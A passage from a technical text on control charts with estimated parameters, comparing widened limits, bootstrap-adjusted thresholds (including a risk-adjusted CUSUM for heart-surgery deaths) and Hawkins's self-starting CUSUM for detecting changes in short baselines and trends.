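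A method that assumes no particular distribution avoids this error but needs a long baseline. The simplest version uses the smallest and largest baseline readings as limits. The probability that they enclose at least 99.73% of the population is

1 − m(0.9973)^(m−1) + (m − 1)(0.9973)^m,

which reaches 90% at 1,440 readings. With 100 readings it is 3%, and with eight it is about one in 5,000. Interpolating between ordered readings makes the limits less conservative when the baseline is long enough. When it is too short, the method has to extrapolate beyond the most extreme readings, and Goedhart and colleagues advise against that for baselines of around 100. They would sooner accept a higher false-alarm rate.

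For a series with eight points, then, normality is an assumption that the analyst cannot avoid and can hardly check.

### The eight-point trend with wider limits

The average-rate correction carries over to a fitted line. For the artificial trend of eight equally spaced points, the residual standard deviation s has six degrees of freedom, and a t variable with six degrees of freedom exceeds 4.904 with probability 0.00135. The upper limit at time t therefore lies

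4.904 × s × √(1 + 1/8 + (t − 4.5)²/42)

above the projected line. This gives 6.2 residual standard deviations at point 9, 7.7 at point 12 and 10.1 at point 16. The new limit restores a false-alarm probability of 0.135% at every point, which the plug-in limit of 3 had exceeded many times over.

With the widened limits, a real jump must be very large before the chart is likely to show it. A point that jumps by J above the true line triggers an alarm when J plus the forecast error exceeds the limit. Over all baselines, the chance of an alarm reaches one half when J is slightly smaller than the limit, because s tends to fall a little below σ.

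| Point | Average-rate limit | Jump with an even chance of detection | Exceedance limit, 90% | Jump with an even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.2s | 5.9σ | 5.3s | 5.0σ |
| 12 | 7.7s | 7.3σ | 5.8s | 5.5σ |
| 16 | 10.1s | 9.6σ | 6.5s | 6.2σ |

With the plug-in limit, a jump of 2.9σ had an even chance of being flagged. If the true line and σ were known, the jump would have to be 3σ. If the quantity normally rises by one σ per step, a jump at point 16 must exceed nine steps of ordinary progress to have an even chance of being flagged under the average-rate limit.

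Gradual acceleration is harder to detect. Suppose the slope doubles after point 8, from one σ per step to two. The gap between the new trend and the old one grows by one σ per step, but the limit also widens, so no new point has an even chance of crossing it until point 21, the thirteenth after the change. Far from the baseline, the limit widens by about 0.76s per step, and an increase in slope of less than about 0.72σ per step never gives any single point an even chance of crossing it.

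The exceedance limit in the table is lower than the average-rate limit, whereas for 25 factory readings it is higher. It keeps the false-alarm probability at or below 0.135% for nine analysts in ten but does not bound it for the tenth, whose line may be far too low by point 16. Averaged over all analysts, the probability is about 0.3% at point 9 and 1.0% at point 16, and nearly all of it comes from that tenth. On a projected trend, a limit with "guaranteed" performance can therefore be more permissive than one set by the average rate, and a user who adopts it should know how bad the remaining 10% of cases are.

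Much of the widening comes from keeping the false-alarm rate used in factories. Goedhart and colleagues observe that small baselines often come from processes with few readings, where a higher rate per reading is acceptable. For a quarterly trend, a rate of 5% per point would mean one false alarm every five years on average. At that rate, the limit for the eight-point trend falls to 2.5s at point 9 and 4.0s at point 16, and the jumps with an even chance of detection fall to 2.4σ and 3.8σ. These jumps are still large, but an analyst might conceivably see one.

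### How much detection speed to give up

Statisticians disagree about how much the wider limits impair the detection of real changes. Does and colleagues "strongly encourage" practitioners to use the exceedance criterion and say it has "minimal effects" on detection. Faraz, Woodall and Heuchenne, in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of the S2 Control Chart with Estimated Parameters*, also found no great harm to detection for a chart that monitors variance. *An alternative design of the two-sided CUSUM chart for monitoring the mean* (2019) describes the loss as marginal. Knoth, however, calls the criterion very conservative, says the wide limits prolong detection delays, and adds that a probability bound on an average run length is hard to explain to the people who use the chart. The 2017 paper that derived the Shewhart limits itself says that a guarantee generally lowers detection performance,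 and leaves the user to balance the two.

Some of this disagreement comes from considering different cases. The table below shows the average number of readings until an alarm for a two-sided Shewhart chart with 25 baseline readings, when the estimates happen to be exactly right.

| Limits | No change | Shift of 1σ | Shift of 3σ | Shift of 5σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, K = 3 | 370 | 44 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
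| Average rate, K = 3.41 | 1,550 | 126 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Exceedance, K = 3.78 | 6,500 | 370 | 4.6 | 1.1 |

The wider limits barely delay detection of a shift of five standard deviations. The delay is severe for a shift of one standard deviation, which takes as long to detect as the designer wanted the chart to run between false alarms. With 1,000 baseline readings, K is only 3.09, so the dispute nearly disappears.

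Widening the limits delays detection less on a CUSUM chart than on a Shewhart chart, because raising the CUSUM's limit h lengthens the time to a false alarm exponentially but the time to detect a lasting shift only in proportion. The upper chart with k = 0.5 and h = 4 has a nominal ARL of 338. If the mean and standard deviation are both estimated from 25 readings, h must rise to about 7.7 for 90% of users to have an ARL of at least 338, by Siegmund's formula. For a user with correct estimates, the time to detect a shift of one standard deviation then rises from about eight readings to about 16. This doubling is more than "marginal", but far less than the Shewhart chart's eightfold increase.

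This agrees with a comparison that Does and colleagues describe, in which all three main charts had limits adjusted to the exceedance criterion. The CUSUM detected lasting shifts fastest for almost all shift sizes and estimation errors. The EWMA was almost as fast, and the Shewhart chart was comparable only for very large shifts. A CUSUM with a small k needs an especially large adjustment.

The case for widening the limits is fairly strong when the baseline has at least a few dozen readings and the chart accumulates evidence across readings. It is weaker when the baseline is a trend estimated from only eight points. The analyst can still choose a suitable limit, but it may be so wide that the absence of an alarm is almost no evidence that nothing has changed.

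Knoth's own proposal may suit a short series better. He sets the limits so that the probability of any false alarm within the planned number of readings, averaged over baselines, equals a chosen value. His designs use 25%, and he suggests 1,000 readings as a typical plan. For the eight-point trend, a plan might cover points 9 to 16 with a 5% probability. A false-alarm probability of 0.625% per point is enough, since eight of these add up to 5%, and the limits become 4.5s at point 9, 5.5s at point 12 and 7.3s at point 16. The user can then say that, if the trend stays as it was, the chance of an alarm in the next eight points is at most 5%.

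### The economists' boundary

Econometricians took on the harder task of controlling the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm when monitoring has no planned end. They started from a known problem with significance tests. An economist who repeats a 5% test for a change in a regression each time new data arrive will eventually reject the hypothesis of no change, even if it is true. In 1996 Chu, Stinchcombe and White proposed comparing an accumulating statistic with a boundary that widens over time, and in 2004 Horváth and colleagues gave a convenient version for linear regressions.

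That version fits the regression to m baseline observations and adds up the forecast errors of the next k. Unlike Page's CUSUM, the sum has no reference value and never resets to zero. The alarm comes when its absolute value exceeds

c × s × √m × (1 + k/m) × (k/(m + k))^γ,

where s is the estimated standard deviation of the errors and γ is a number from 0 up to but not including ½. A larger γ makes the chart quicker to detect changes soon after monitoring starts. With γ = 0 the last factor is 1 and the boundary is a straight line in k. The value of c then depends only on the chosen probability, and for 5% it is 2.24.

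The case of a flat centre line shows why this works. After k new readings the sum has variance σ²(k + k²/m), where the first term comes from the new readings and the second from the error in the baseline mean. Divided by σ√m(1 + k/m), the sum behaves like Brownian motion, the continuous form of a random walk, observed at time k/(m + k). This time approaches 1 as k goes to infinity, so even endless monitoring stays within one unit of Brownian time. The probability that Brownian motion strays more than 2.24 from zero in that unit is 5%.

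With normal, independent readings and a known σ, the total false-alarm probability is therefore at most 5% for a baseline of any length. Estimating σ raises this upper bound, averaged over the distribution of s, to 12% for eight baseline readings, 6.9% for 25 and 5.4% for 100. These excesses are small compared with the eleven-fold inflation from a seven-day EARS baseline, partly because 2.24 is not far into the tail.

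Widening the limits delays detection, and the delay is longer for shifts that occur later. With eight baseline readings and γ = 0, the boundary starts at 6.3σ and rises by 0.79σ per reading, assuming s is correct. If the mean shifts by 2σ as monitoring begins, the sum crosses the boundary at about the sixth reading. If the same shift comes after 40 readings without a shift, the sum takes about 32 more readings to cross. A lasting shift smaller than 0.79σ may never produce an alarm, because the boundary rises faster than the sum.

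### The boundary and a time trend

Horváth and his co-authors require the averages of the explanatory variables' squares and cross-products to approach fixed values as data accumulate. A variable that fluctuates around a constant level meets this condition, but time does not, because the average of t² over n points grows roughly as n²/3. Measuring time in different units does not fix this, since every monitored point still lies beyond the baseline. The 5% guarantee therefore does not cover a straight line fitted against time.

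The failure is large. For a trend fitted to m equally spaced points, the forecast errors share the error in the slope, and their sum has an extra variance that grows with the fourth power of k. Scaled in the same way as before, the variance of the sum is

k/(m + k) + 3k²/(m² − 1).

The first term never exceeds 1, and the boundary allows for it, but the second grows without limit. With eight baseline points and eight new ones, the terms are 0.5 and 3.05. Once the estimation of σ is included, the sum has a 28% probability of lying outside the "5%" boundary at point 16 alone. The probability is 55% at point 24 and tends to 100% as more points are added.

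A longer baseline delays the false alarms but does not prevent them. Once the monitored stretch is as long as the baseline, the variance is about 3.5 for any large m, and the probability of being outside the boundary is 23%.

A boundary that avoided this would have to grow with the square of k, as the accumulated slope error does. The sum of residuals after a real acceleration also grows with the square of k, so it would eventually cross the boundary only if its coefficient were larger. If the boundary allowed for two standard errors of the slope, an increase in slope of less than 0.31σ per step in the eight-point example might never cross it. For a trend that normally rises by one σ per step, that would leave accelerations of up to 31% undetected indefinitely, even on a chart that used every new point.

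## Bootstrap-adjusted thresholds for monitoring heart surgery

An analyst can widen limits by formula only if the distribution of the estimation error is known, as it is for normal readings on a Shewhart chart. No such formula exists for a chart of deaths after heart surgery, where each patient's risk comes from a regression. The bootstrap instead simulates the error by drawing many new samples from the data, or from a distribution fitted to them, and repeating the estimation on each one to see how much the result varies. Gandy and Kvaløy's *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* uses this approach to find thresholds that meet the exceedance criterion on many kinds of chart.

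### How the method works

Suppose an analyst wants a CUSUM chart whose average run length (ARL) is at least 500 with 90% probability. The steps are:

1. Estimate the mean and standard deviation from the baseline, and calculate the plug-in threshold c, which would give an ARL of 500 if the estimates were exactly right.
2. Treat the estimated distribution as the true one, and draw a new baseline of the same length from it.
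3. Estimate the mean and standard deviation again from this resample, as a second analyst would who had collected it.
4. Calculate two thresholds for the second analyst's chart. One is the threshold they would *use*, believing their own estimates. The other is the threshold the chart would *need* for an ARL of 500 when its readings come from the distribution in step 2.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and record the needed threshold divided by the used one each time.
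6. Multiply c by the 90th percentile of these ratios.

The analyst cannot calculate the threshold the real chart needs, because the true distribution is unknown. In the simulation the true distribution is known, so the analyst can calculate the shortfall for every resample. The method assumes that the real chart's shortfall behaves like the simulated ones.

Gandy and Kvaløy write the comparison as a difference, used minus needed, and recommend taking logarithms first, which turns the difference into a ratio. (Their algorithm as printed calls for the 90th percentile of used minus needed, but their proof uses the 10th, which is the one that raises the threshold.)

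A *parametric* bootstrap draws resamples from a fitted distribution, such as the normal, while a *nonparametric* bootstrap draws them with replacement from the baseline readings themselves. The nonparametric bootstrap assumes no shape for the distribution, but it cannot produce a reading more extreme than those already observed. Gandy and Kvaløy therefore prefer the parametric bootstrap for Shewhart charts, whose limits lie far out in the tails.

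The guarantee was tested on 1,000 simulated normal baselines, using a CUSUM with a target ARL of 100. With 50 baseline readings, the parametric bootstrap met the target in 89.6% of cases and the nonparametric bootstrap in 86.8%, compared with the intended 90%. With 500 readings, both were within a percentage point of 90%. When the data were strongly skewed, the parametric bootstrap no longer met the target often enough because it still assumed a normal distribution. The nonparametric bootstrap did well on the skewed data, especially with 500 readings.

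### A baseline of 100 readings

Gandy and Kvaløy give a small example in *spcadjust*, their 2017 article about the software package of that name. They simulated 100 baseline readings from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and estimated the mean as −0.028 and the standard deviation as 0.921. For a chart designed to detect a rise of 1 in the mean, with a target ARL of 500, the plug-in threshold is 4.1 and the adjusted threshold is 5.5.

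If a resample's mean is one standard error lower than the original estimate and its standard deviation is the same, the second analyst would use a threshold of 4.1 but need about 4.8 by Siegmund's formula, a ratio of 1.18. The adjustment multiplies 4.1 by the 90th percentile of these ratios, which was 1.34, to give 5.5.

The readings were simulated, so the result can be checked against the true distribution. By the same formula, the chart's actual ARL is about 225 with the plug-in threshold and about 800 with the adjusted one. The correct threshold was about 5.0. The bootstrap overshot because it sets a threshold high enough for nine analysts in ten, and most of them need a lower one.

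Gandy and Kvaløy then ran the chart on new data. On a series without a change, the plug-in threshold gave a false alarm but the adjusted threshold did not. In a second series, the mean rose from observation 81 onwards. The plug-in threshold gave two false alarms before the rise, while the adjusted threshold gave none and detected the rise only slightly later.

They used only 50 resamples and say that a real application needs more. The 90th percentile of 50 ratios depends on the five or six largest, so the adjusted threshold has a standard error of about 0.3. A second run could easily have given 5.2 or 5.8. With 1,000 resamples, the standard error would be about 0.06.

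For some charts the simulation is unnecessary. Faraz, Heuchenne and Saniga, in *An Exact Method for Designing Shewhart X̄ and S2 Control Charts*, show that with normal data the parametric bootstrap only approximates a limit that analysts can calculate exactly from a variant of the t distribution. In the package's own Shewhart example, with 250 baseline readings and a target ARL of 370, 50 resamples gave limits of 3.21 standard deviations, close to the 3.19 from the tolerance-interval formula. The bootstrap can also give a lower bound on the ARL for a fixed limit. With the same 250 readings and the usual limit of 3, the ARL is at least 213 with 90% confidence.

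### Deaths after heart surgery

Surgeons operate on patients with very different risks, so a chart of raw death counts would penalise those who take the hardest cases. In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) developed a CUSUM that allows for each patient's risk but treated the estimated risks as exact. They applied it to operations performed at a British heart-surgery centre between 1992 and 1998. Jones and Steiner (2012) later studied the resulting error in *Assessing the effect of estimation error on risk-adjusted CUSUM chart performance* and briefly mentioned a similar bootstrap.

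Gandy and Kvaløy's package contains 5,595 of these operations, with some random noise added. The first two years, with 1,769 operations, are the baseline, and the remaining five years are for monitoring. The outcome is death within 30 days. The risk model is a logistic regression,

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b√(Parsonnet score),

where p is the patient's probability of dying and the Parsonnet score combines several risk factors into one number. The square root is there because the score's effect was not linear.

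One chart looks for a rise of 0.75 in the log odds of death, which roughly doubles the average death rate, from 6.1% to 12.1%. After each operation, the surgeon's sum changes by

- log(p₁/p₀) if the patient dies, and
- log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if the patient survives,

where p₀ is the risk from the regression and p₁ is the same patient's risk after the rise. The death of a patient with an average risk of 6.1% adds 0.68, and the survival of such a patient subtracts 0.07. For a patient with a 30% risk, a death adds only 0.46 and a survival subtracts 0.29. A second chart looks for a halving of the death rate in the same way.

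The target average run length was 10,000 operations, more than the whole data set contains. Gandy and Kvaløy bootstrapped by resampling whole patients, keeping each outcome with its Parsonnet score.

| Chart | Plug-in threshold | Adjusted threshold | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled death rate | 5.065 | 6.157 | 22% |
| Halved death rate | 4.469 | 6.271 | 40% |

A baseline of 1,769 operations with a death rate of 6.1% contains only about 108 deaths, so the standard error of the estimated rate is almost 0.6 percentage points. If the true rate were 6.9%, about one baseline in ten would still give an estimate of 6.1% or less. With an estimate of 6.1% and a true rate of 6.9%, the ARL of the doubling chart with the plug-in threshold would be roughly 3,500 operations instead of 10,000, assuming every patient had the average risk.

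All the surgeons' charts use the same risk model. If it underestimates the risk, every surgeon gets more false alarms, and a hospital that saw several alarms in one year might wrongly treat each as independent evidence of a problem. Gandy and Kvaløy consider a guarantee for the individual baseline particularly relevant here.

Gandy and Kvaløy plotted charts for four surgeons. On the chart for increased mortality, the second surgeon's sum began to rise after a while and passed both thresholds. They suggest that this surgeon may have started to receive cases that were harder in ways the Parsonnet score does not fully capture. On the chart for decreased mortality, one surgeon's sum passed both thresholds. The third surgeon's sum passed the plug-in threshold but stayed below the adjusted one, so they do not count it as a true signal.

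The adjustment therefore changed the verdict on one surgeon in one direction. We can't tell whether it removed a false alarm or hid a real improvement, because the third surgeon's true death rate is unknown. The baseline also pools all the surgeons, so a surgeon who had always been better than the centre's average would eventually trigger the second chart without any change in performance.

Both adjusted thresholds again come from only 50 resamples, despite the advice to use more. They also assume that the mix of Parsonnet scores is about the same for every surgeon and stays the same for all seven years.

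### The cost in detection speed

A slower alarm exposes more patients to the higher risk. If a surgeon's death rate doubled, the sum would rise by about 0.025 per operation on average, again assuming patients of average risk. The higher threshold would delay the alarm by about 44 operations, from roughly 175 to 219. About five patients would die during those extra operations, instead of two or three at the baseline rate.

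In *CUSUM Charts with Controlled Conditional Performance Under Estimated Parameters*, Saleh and her colleagues used the bootstrap to make CUSUM charts of normally distributed readings meet the exceedance criterion. They call the effect on detection "relatively small". The chart becomes a little slower, according to a summary by Does and colleagues.

How much the higher threshold delays detection depends on the length of the baseline. In the example with 100 baseline readings, raising the threshold from 4.1 to 5.5 lengthens the average time to detect a rise of one standard deviation from 7.6 readings to 10.0. With 25 baseline readings the time doubles, as it did with the limit widened by formula. The bootstrap has no advantage over the formula in detection time, because both methods are meant to give the same threshold.

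Lombard and Hawkins object that bootstrap thresholds need a substantial baseline and that the analyst must recalculate them whenever the in-control mean or variance shifts permanently. According to Does and colleagues, repeated runs on the same data also give different thresholds, so users should average about 100 runs. For normally distributed data, they recommend a faster and more accurate method by Diko and colleagues, which uses Siegmund's formula to calculate the ARL for many simulated baselines. The bootstrap remains useful where no formula exists, as with the surgical charts.

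### Resampling eight points on a trend

The artificial trend of eight equally spaced points is a much harder test, and the two standard ways of resampling it both fail.

The first way is to resample residuals. The analyst fits a line, draws eight residuals with replacement, and adds them back to the line to make a new baseline. But a fitted line lies closer to its own points than the true line does. With eight points and two estimated coefficients, the mean squared residual is on average 6/8 of the true variance σ². The package's regression chart does not divide residuals by their estimated standard deviation, so this error would make its threshold too low. The package's simpler regression example has 500 observations, so the factor there is almost 1.

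Multiplying each residual by √(8/6) corrects the average variance, but the set still contains only eight values, and least squares limits their size. With eight equally spaced points, no residual can exceed 2.28s, where s is the estimated standard deviation, or 2.64s after the correction. A simulated future point made by adding one of these residuals to the original line can therefore never lie more than 3s above that line. The simulated false-alarm rate for a limit set at 3s would be zero, whatever the true rate.

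The second way, which Gandy and Kvaløy recommend for regression charts in general, is to resample pairs, each of which, on a trend, is a time and its value. Resampling pairs works for heart surgery because future patients resemble past ones, so the scores in a resample are a fair sample of the scores to come. On a trend, the resampled "future" would again consist of times 1 to 8, although the real future times all come later. The fitted line is most accurate over times 1 to 8, and an error in its slope makes some residuals there too high and others too low. The variance of the forecast error for a new measurement averages 1.25σ² over those eight times, but it is 4.27σ² at point 16.

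Resampling pairs also damages the baseline. A resample of eight contains about five different points on average, and one resample in ten leaves out both the first and the last point, which affect the slope most.

A parametric bootstrap can avoid these problems by simulating the actual future dates. The analyst fits a line to the eight points, calculates s, and then:

1. simulates a new baseline at times 1 to 8 from the fitted line, with normal scatter of standard deviation s;
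2. fits a new line to this baseline and estimates the scatter again;
3. simulates many possible sets of points at times 9 to 16 from the *original* line, and runs a CUSUM on their standardised residuals from the *new* line;
4. finds the threshold that would keep the probability of a false alarm in those eight points at 5%;
5. repeats all this many times and takes the 90th percentile of the thresholds.

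With k = 0.5, a rough calculation gives a threshold of about 17, whereas about 3 would be enough if the line and σ were known exactly. Most of the difference comes from error in the estimated slope. The sum of eight new residuals has a standard deviation of 10.7σ when measured from a fitted line, compared with 2.8σ from the true line. An analyst who used the plug-in threshold of 3 would have at least a 27% chance of a false alarm by point 16, instead of 5%.

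For normally distributed data, this bootstrap is exact apart from random error due to the limited number of simulations. The level, slope and scatter of the original line cancel out of the standardised residuals, so any eight equally spaced points give the same threshold. The chart can still detect only large changes. The slope would have to increase by about 0.55σ per step from point 8 onwards to give a 50% chance of an alarm by point 16. For a trend that normally rises by one σ per step, that is a 55% increase in slope.

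The threshold also depends on several assumptions that the analyst cannot check with eight points. The analyst has to know when the new points will arrive. If the next eight came at intervals twice as long, the slope error would contribute 56% more to the sum of the residuals, and a threshold of 17 would be too low.

It would also be too low if neighbouring deviations were correlated, since the slope would then be less certain than the simulation assumes and s would tend to be too small. Weiss and colleagues applied Gandy and Kvaløy's method to correlated readings, according to Does and colleagues. Following that study would require estimating the correlation, which the eight points hardly allow.

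Every simulated trend is also a straight line, because the analyst fitted one. If the true trend curves upwards, the simulation will not show it, however many resamples the analyst runs.

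## Hawkins's self-starting CUSUM

Douglas Hawkins's *Self-Starting CUSUM Charts for Location and Scale* (1987) proposed a chart whose baseline grows with each reading, whereas wider limits and bootstrap thresholds keep the baseline fixed and allow for its error. The chart compares each reading with all earlier readings, then adds it to the baseline, so monitoring can start as early as the third reading. If the data are normal and independent, the chart has exactly the same average run length (ARL) as one that uses the true mean and standard deviation.

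### From readings to normal scores

Lombard and Hawkins set out the construction. For reading number n, the analyst:

1. calculates the mean x̄ₙ₋₁ and standard deviation sₙ₋₁ of all earlier readings;
2. standardises the new reading, Wₙ = (xₙ − x̄ₙ₋₁)/sₙ₋₁;
3. multiplies Wₙ by √((n − 1)/n), which gives a value from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom;
4. replaces this t value by the *normal score* Uₙ, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with the same probability;
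5. adds Uₙ to an ordinary CUSUM, and xₙ to the baseline.

Suppose the first four readings are 49, 51, 50 and 52, with a mean of 50.5 and a standard deviation of 1.29, and the fifth is 54. The fifth reading is 2.71 estimated standard deviations above the mean, which step 3 converts to a t value of 2.42. A t variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2.42 with probability 0.047, and a normal variable exceeds 1.68 with the same probability, so the score is 1.68. After 100 earlier readings, the same 2.71 would give a score of 2.64. After only four, a reading would have to be more than ten estimated standard deviations above the mean for its score to reach 3.

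Quesenberry, whose simulations tested the factory chart with 25 samples, plotted scores of this kind on a Shewhart chart in 1991.

### Why the scores are independent

On a chart with a fixed baseline, the same error in the mean affects every new reading. On Hawkins's chart, the successive deviations xₙ − x̄ₙ₋₁ and xₙ₊₁ − x̄ₙ are uncorrelated, even though their baselines share most of their readings. The shared readings add σ²/n to the covariance, but xₙ is also part of the next mean. A high xₙ raises the mean that xₙ₊₁ is compared with, which contributes −σ²/n and exactly cancels the first term.

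Zero correlation does not prove that the scores are independent, because they also depend on the estimated standard deviation. Independence follows from a theorem by Debabrata Basu. The t value for reading n has the same distribution whatever the true mean and standard deviation are, while x̄ₙ and sₙ together contain all the information in the first n readings about those two values. For normal data, Basu's theorem implies that the t value is independent of x̄ₙ and sₙ. Later scores depend on the first n readings only through x̄ₙ and sₙ, so they are also independent of the score for reading n.

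The self-starting CUSUM receives independent standard normal scores, as its usual limits assume. An upper chart with k = 0.5 and h = 4 has an average run length (ARL) of about 338 whether it starts after eight readings or 800. With a fixed baseline of eight readings, estimating the mean one standard error too low cuts the ARL to 47.

The result depends on normality. Lombard and Hawkins say that a fully satisfactory self-starting CUSUM based on a specified distribution exists only for the normal. For other distributions with several unknown parameters, the method can handle only one, and the analyst has to know the rest.

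### Recursive residuals on a trend

Brown, Durbin and Evans had already developed the equivalent for regression lines in 1975. The analyst fits a line to all points before time t, forecasts the next one, and divides the forecast error by the factor used for a projected line, √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/Sxx), recalculating n, t̄ and Sxx at each refit. The result is a *recursive residual*, which Dufour (1982) describes as a standardised one-step-ahead prediction error. If the line never changes, these residuals are uncorrelated, with mean zero and constant variance. If the data are also normal, the residuals are independent. Dividing each by the standard deviation estimated from the earlier points gives a t value with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which the analyst converts to a normal score as before.

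Brown, Durbin and Evans used the residuals to test a finished series, adding them up without Page's resets. According to the documentation for the statistics package Stata, Ploberger and Krämer found in simulations that this test detects early changes better, and late changes less well, than a test based on a single line fitted to the whole series. A monitoring chart can't use the whole-series test, because it has to test each point before the later ones exist.

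For the artificial trend of eight points, refitting the line after every new point keeps a slope error from producing ever larger residuals, which is the worst fault of a projected line. Suppose the slope fitted to the first eight points is one standard error too low. On a fixed line, the mean residual grows from 0.69σ at point 9 to 1.93σ at point 17. With refitting, it shrinks to 0.16σ by point 17 because the later points gradually correct the slope.

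Limits can therefore narrow over time. On the fixed line, the average-rate limit widens from 6.2 residual standard deviations at point 9 to 10.1 at point 16. With refitting, it starts at the same 6.2 but falls to 4.9 at point 12 and 4.2 at point 16. A sudden jump at point 16, after seven ordinary points, is much easier to detect on the refitted chart.

The CUSUM threshold also stays low. To keep the probability of a false alarm over points 9 to 16 at 5%, a self-starting chart with k = 0.5 needs a threshold of about 3, the same as for a known line. The bootstrap threshold for a fixed line was about 17. (The bootstrap aimed to hold the 5% for nine analysts in ten, while the self-starting chart holds it on average over all of them.)

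### How the chart absorbs a change

The method is less sensitive to real changes in trend. Suppose the slope rises by d per step after point 8. Point 9 then lies d above the old line, and dividing by 1.27 gives an average recursive residual of 0.79d. When the analyst adds point 9 to the fit, its excess of d raises the forecast for point 10 by 0.44d. Point 10 lies 2d above the old line but only 1.56d above the new forecast, and dividing by 1.24 gives an average recursive residual of 1.26d.

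| Point | Average distance above the old line, if known | Average recursive residual |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | d | 0.79d |
| 10 | 2d | 1.26d |
| 11 | 3d | 1.54d |
| 12 | 4d | 1.71d |
| 16 | 8d | 1.87d |
| 24 | 16d | 1.63d |

The average residual peaks at 1.88d around point 15, then declines as points from the new trend start to dominate the fit. If d is less than about 0.27σ, the average score never exceeds k = 0.5, so the CUSUM does not tend to rise. If a quantity normally grows by one σ per step, its growth rate could therefore increase by up to about 27% and be absorbed into the baseline without any systematic signal.

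Larger changes take longer to detect than they would with a known line. If the slope doubles from one σ per step to two, a CUSUM with h = 4 and a known line would signal at the third new point, ignoring random scatter. Refitting the line delays the signal to the fifth. The large residuals also increase the estimate of σ, which makes later residuals smaller relative to it, and the conversion to normal scores reduces them slightly more. Together, these effects delay the signal to about the seventh new point.

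Even so, the self-starting chart detects an early acceleration about as well as the bootstrap chart. By a rough calculation, the self-starting chart with a threshold of 3 has an even chance of raising an alarm by point 16 if the slope increases by 0.6σ per step, compared with 0.55σ for the bootstrap chart. Both charts have only eight points from the old trend. Allowing for that uncertainty by raising the threshold on a fixed line loses about as much sensitivity over this period as letting the line move.

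The charts differ more if nobody has noticed the change by then. On a chart with a fixed line, the gap keeps growing, although so does the error caused by misestimating the slope. A self-starting chart gradually absorbs the faster growth into its baseline, so the evidence of the change fades. If growth later returned to its original pace, the chart might signal a slowdown even though it had never signalled the acceleration.

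### The dispute over the first readings

In their 1998 monograph on CUSUM charts, Hawkins and Olwell wrote that the self-starting approach removes the estimation problem completely. Keefe, Woodall and Jones-Farmer disputed this in *The Conditional In-Control Performance of Self-Starting Control Charts* (2015). They simulated many users whose first readings differed by chance, and calculated each user's ARL given those readings. The ARLs varied significantly from user to user, but surprisingly little compared with those of fixed-baseline charts.

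Both parts of that finding follow from how the error shrinks. If the mean of the first eight readings is one standard error too low, the next reading appears 0.35 standard deviations too high on average. This error halves after eight more readings and falls to a quarter after 24 more, whereas with a fixed baseline it would not shrink. A user with an unlucky start therefore faces a higher risk of a false alarm at first, but if none occurs, the chart soon behaves almost as designed.

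This variation is consistent with the independence of the scores, which holds when one averages over all possible first readings. Given a particular user's first eight readings and true mean, the next scores have a nonzero mean.

Lombard and Hawkins's objection to the conditional ARL, described earlier, was a reply to this study. They argue that Keefe and colleagues studied a different procedure, because Hawkins's method requires fresh first readings after every alarm. *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance* (Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does, 2019) confirms that Keefe and colleagues reset the estimates to their initial values after an alarm. Lombard and Hawkins conclude that the self-starting CUSUM completely solves the estimation problem.

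Their reply is correct about the long-run average, but the expected time to the first alarm does not depend on what the user does after it. In any one run, an unlucky start raises the chance of an early false alarm, whatever the restart rule.

### A history that happens only once

A historical trend may have only one run, so neither ARL helps the analyst much. The unconditional ARL averages over runs that will never take place, and the conditional ARL depends on the true line, which is unknown.

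Bayesian statistics can express the risk using only what the analyst knows, by starting from a prior distribution for the unknown values and updating it with the data. If the prior is uniform for the line's level and slope and proportional to 1/σ² for the variance, the forecast distribution for the next point, given the points so far, is exactly the t distribution that the self-starting chart uses. An analyst with no other information can therefore say, after seeing the eight points, that the probability of a false alarm over the next eight is 5%. This probability describes the analyst's uncertainty, and the true rate for this particular baseline may be higher or lower.

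Alarms on several charts built from the same early points are not independent evidence, so a second chart's alarm adds little to the first. The same was true of the surgeons' charts that shared one risk model.

### How many readings before the change

*A comparative study of self-starting CUSUM control charts for location shifts* (Bourazas, 2024) measured how much history a self-starting chart needs before it can detect a change. It compared Hawkins's chart with a Bayesian alternative, the Predictive Ratio CUSUM. For each new reading, the Bayesian chart calculates two probability densities, one from the data so far and another shifted by the change the user wants to detect, and adds the logarithm of their ratio to a running sum. The study tested the Bayesian chart with an uninformative prior and with one worth four extra readings.

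All the charts were two-sided, with an ARL of 370 when nothing changed. The table gives the average number of readings from a shift of half a standard deviation in the mean to the alarm, for charts designed to detect a shift of that size.

| Readings before the shift | Hawkins's chart | Bayesian, no prior information | Bayesian, informative prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 289 | 310 | 266 |
| 20 | 208 | 218 | 183 |
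| 50 | 91 | 94 | 82 |
| 100 | 46 | 46 | 43 |

Siegmund's formula gives an average delay of about 29 readings when the mean is known. When a self-starting chart has only ten readings before the shift, the average delay is not far below 370 readings, the average run length with no shift. Most of these charts miss the change, absorb it into their estimate of the mean, and eventually give an alarm by chance.

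If the mean shifts by δ after m readings, the baseline mean moves towards the new level, and the average score falls roughly in proportion to m/(m + j) after j more readings. With k set to half the shift, the average score drops below k once j exceeds m, so the user has about m readings in which to detect the shift. For m = 10 and δ = 0.5, the sum gains only about 1 on average in that time, while its limit is about 8. For m = 100, it would gain about 10.

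Larger shifts can be detected with less history. For shifts of one standard deviation or more, Bourazas found that performance stopped improving beyond a certain number of earlier readings. Charts with a larger k did better for large shifts but were more likely to absorb small ones into the baseline estimate. With ten earlier readings, raising Hawkins's k from 0.25 to 0.5 lengthened the delay in detecting the shift of half a standard deviation from 289 to 332.

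With no prior information, the Bayesian chart performed almost the same as Hawkins's, as expected, since both use the same t distribution for the next reading. The informative prior helped mainly when the history was short. However, Bourazas centred it on the true mean and variance, so the improvement is a best case. A prior centred on the wrong value would again give the chart a wrong baseline.

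### Rules for delaying the update

An analyst can try to keep shifted data out of the baseline by updating it only when the process appears to be in control. Huberts and colleagues showed why this matters in a 2019 study. They started charts with five subgroups of five readings and updated them after each of 1,995 more subgroups. At each subgroup, the mean had a 1% chance of shifting by half a standard deviation, and a shift lasted until the chart signalled.

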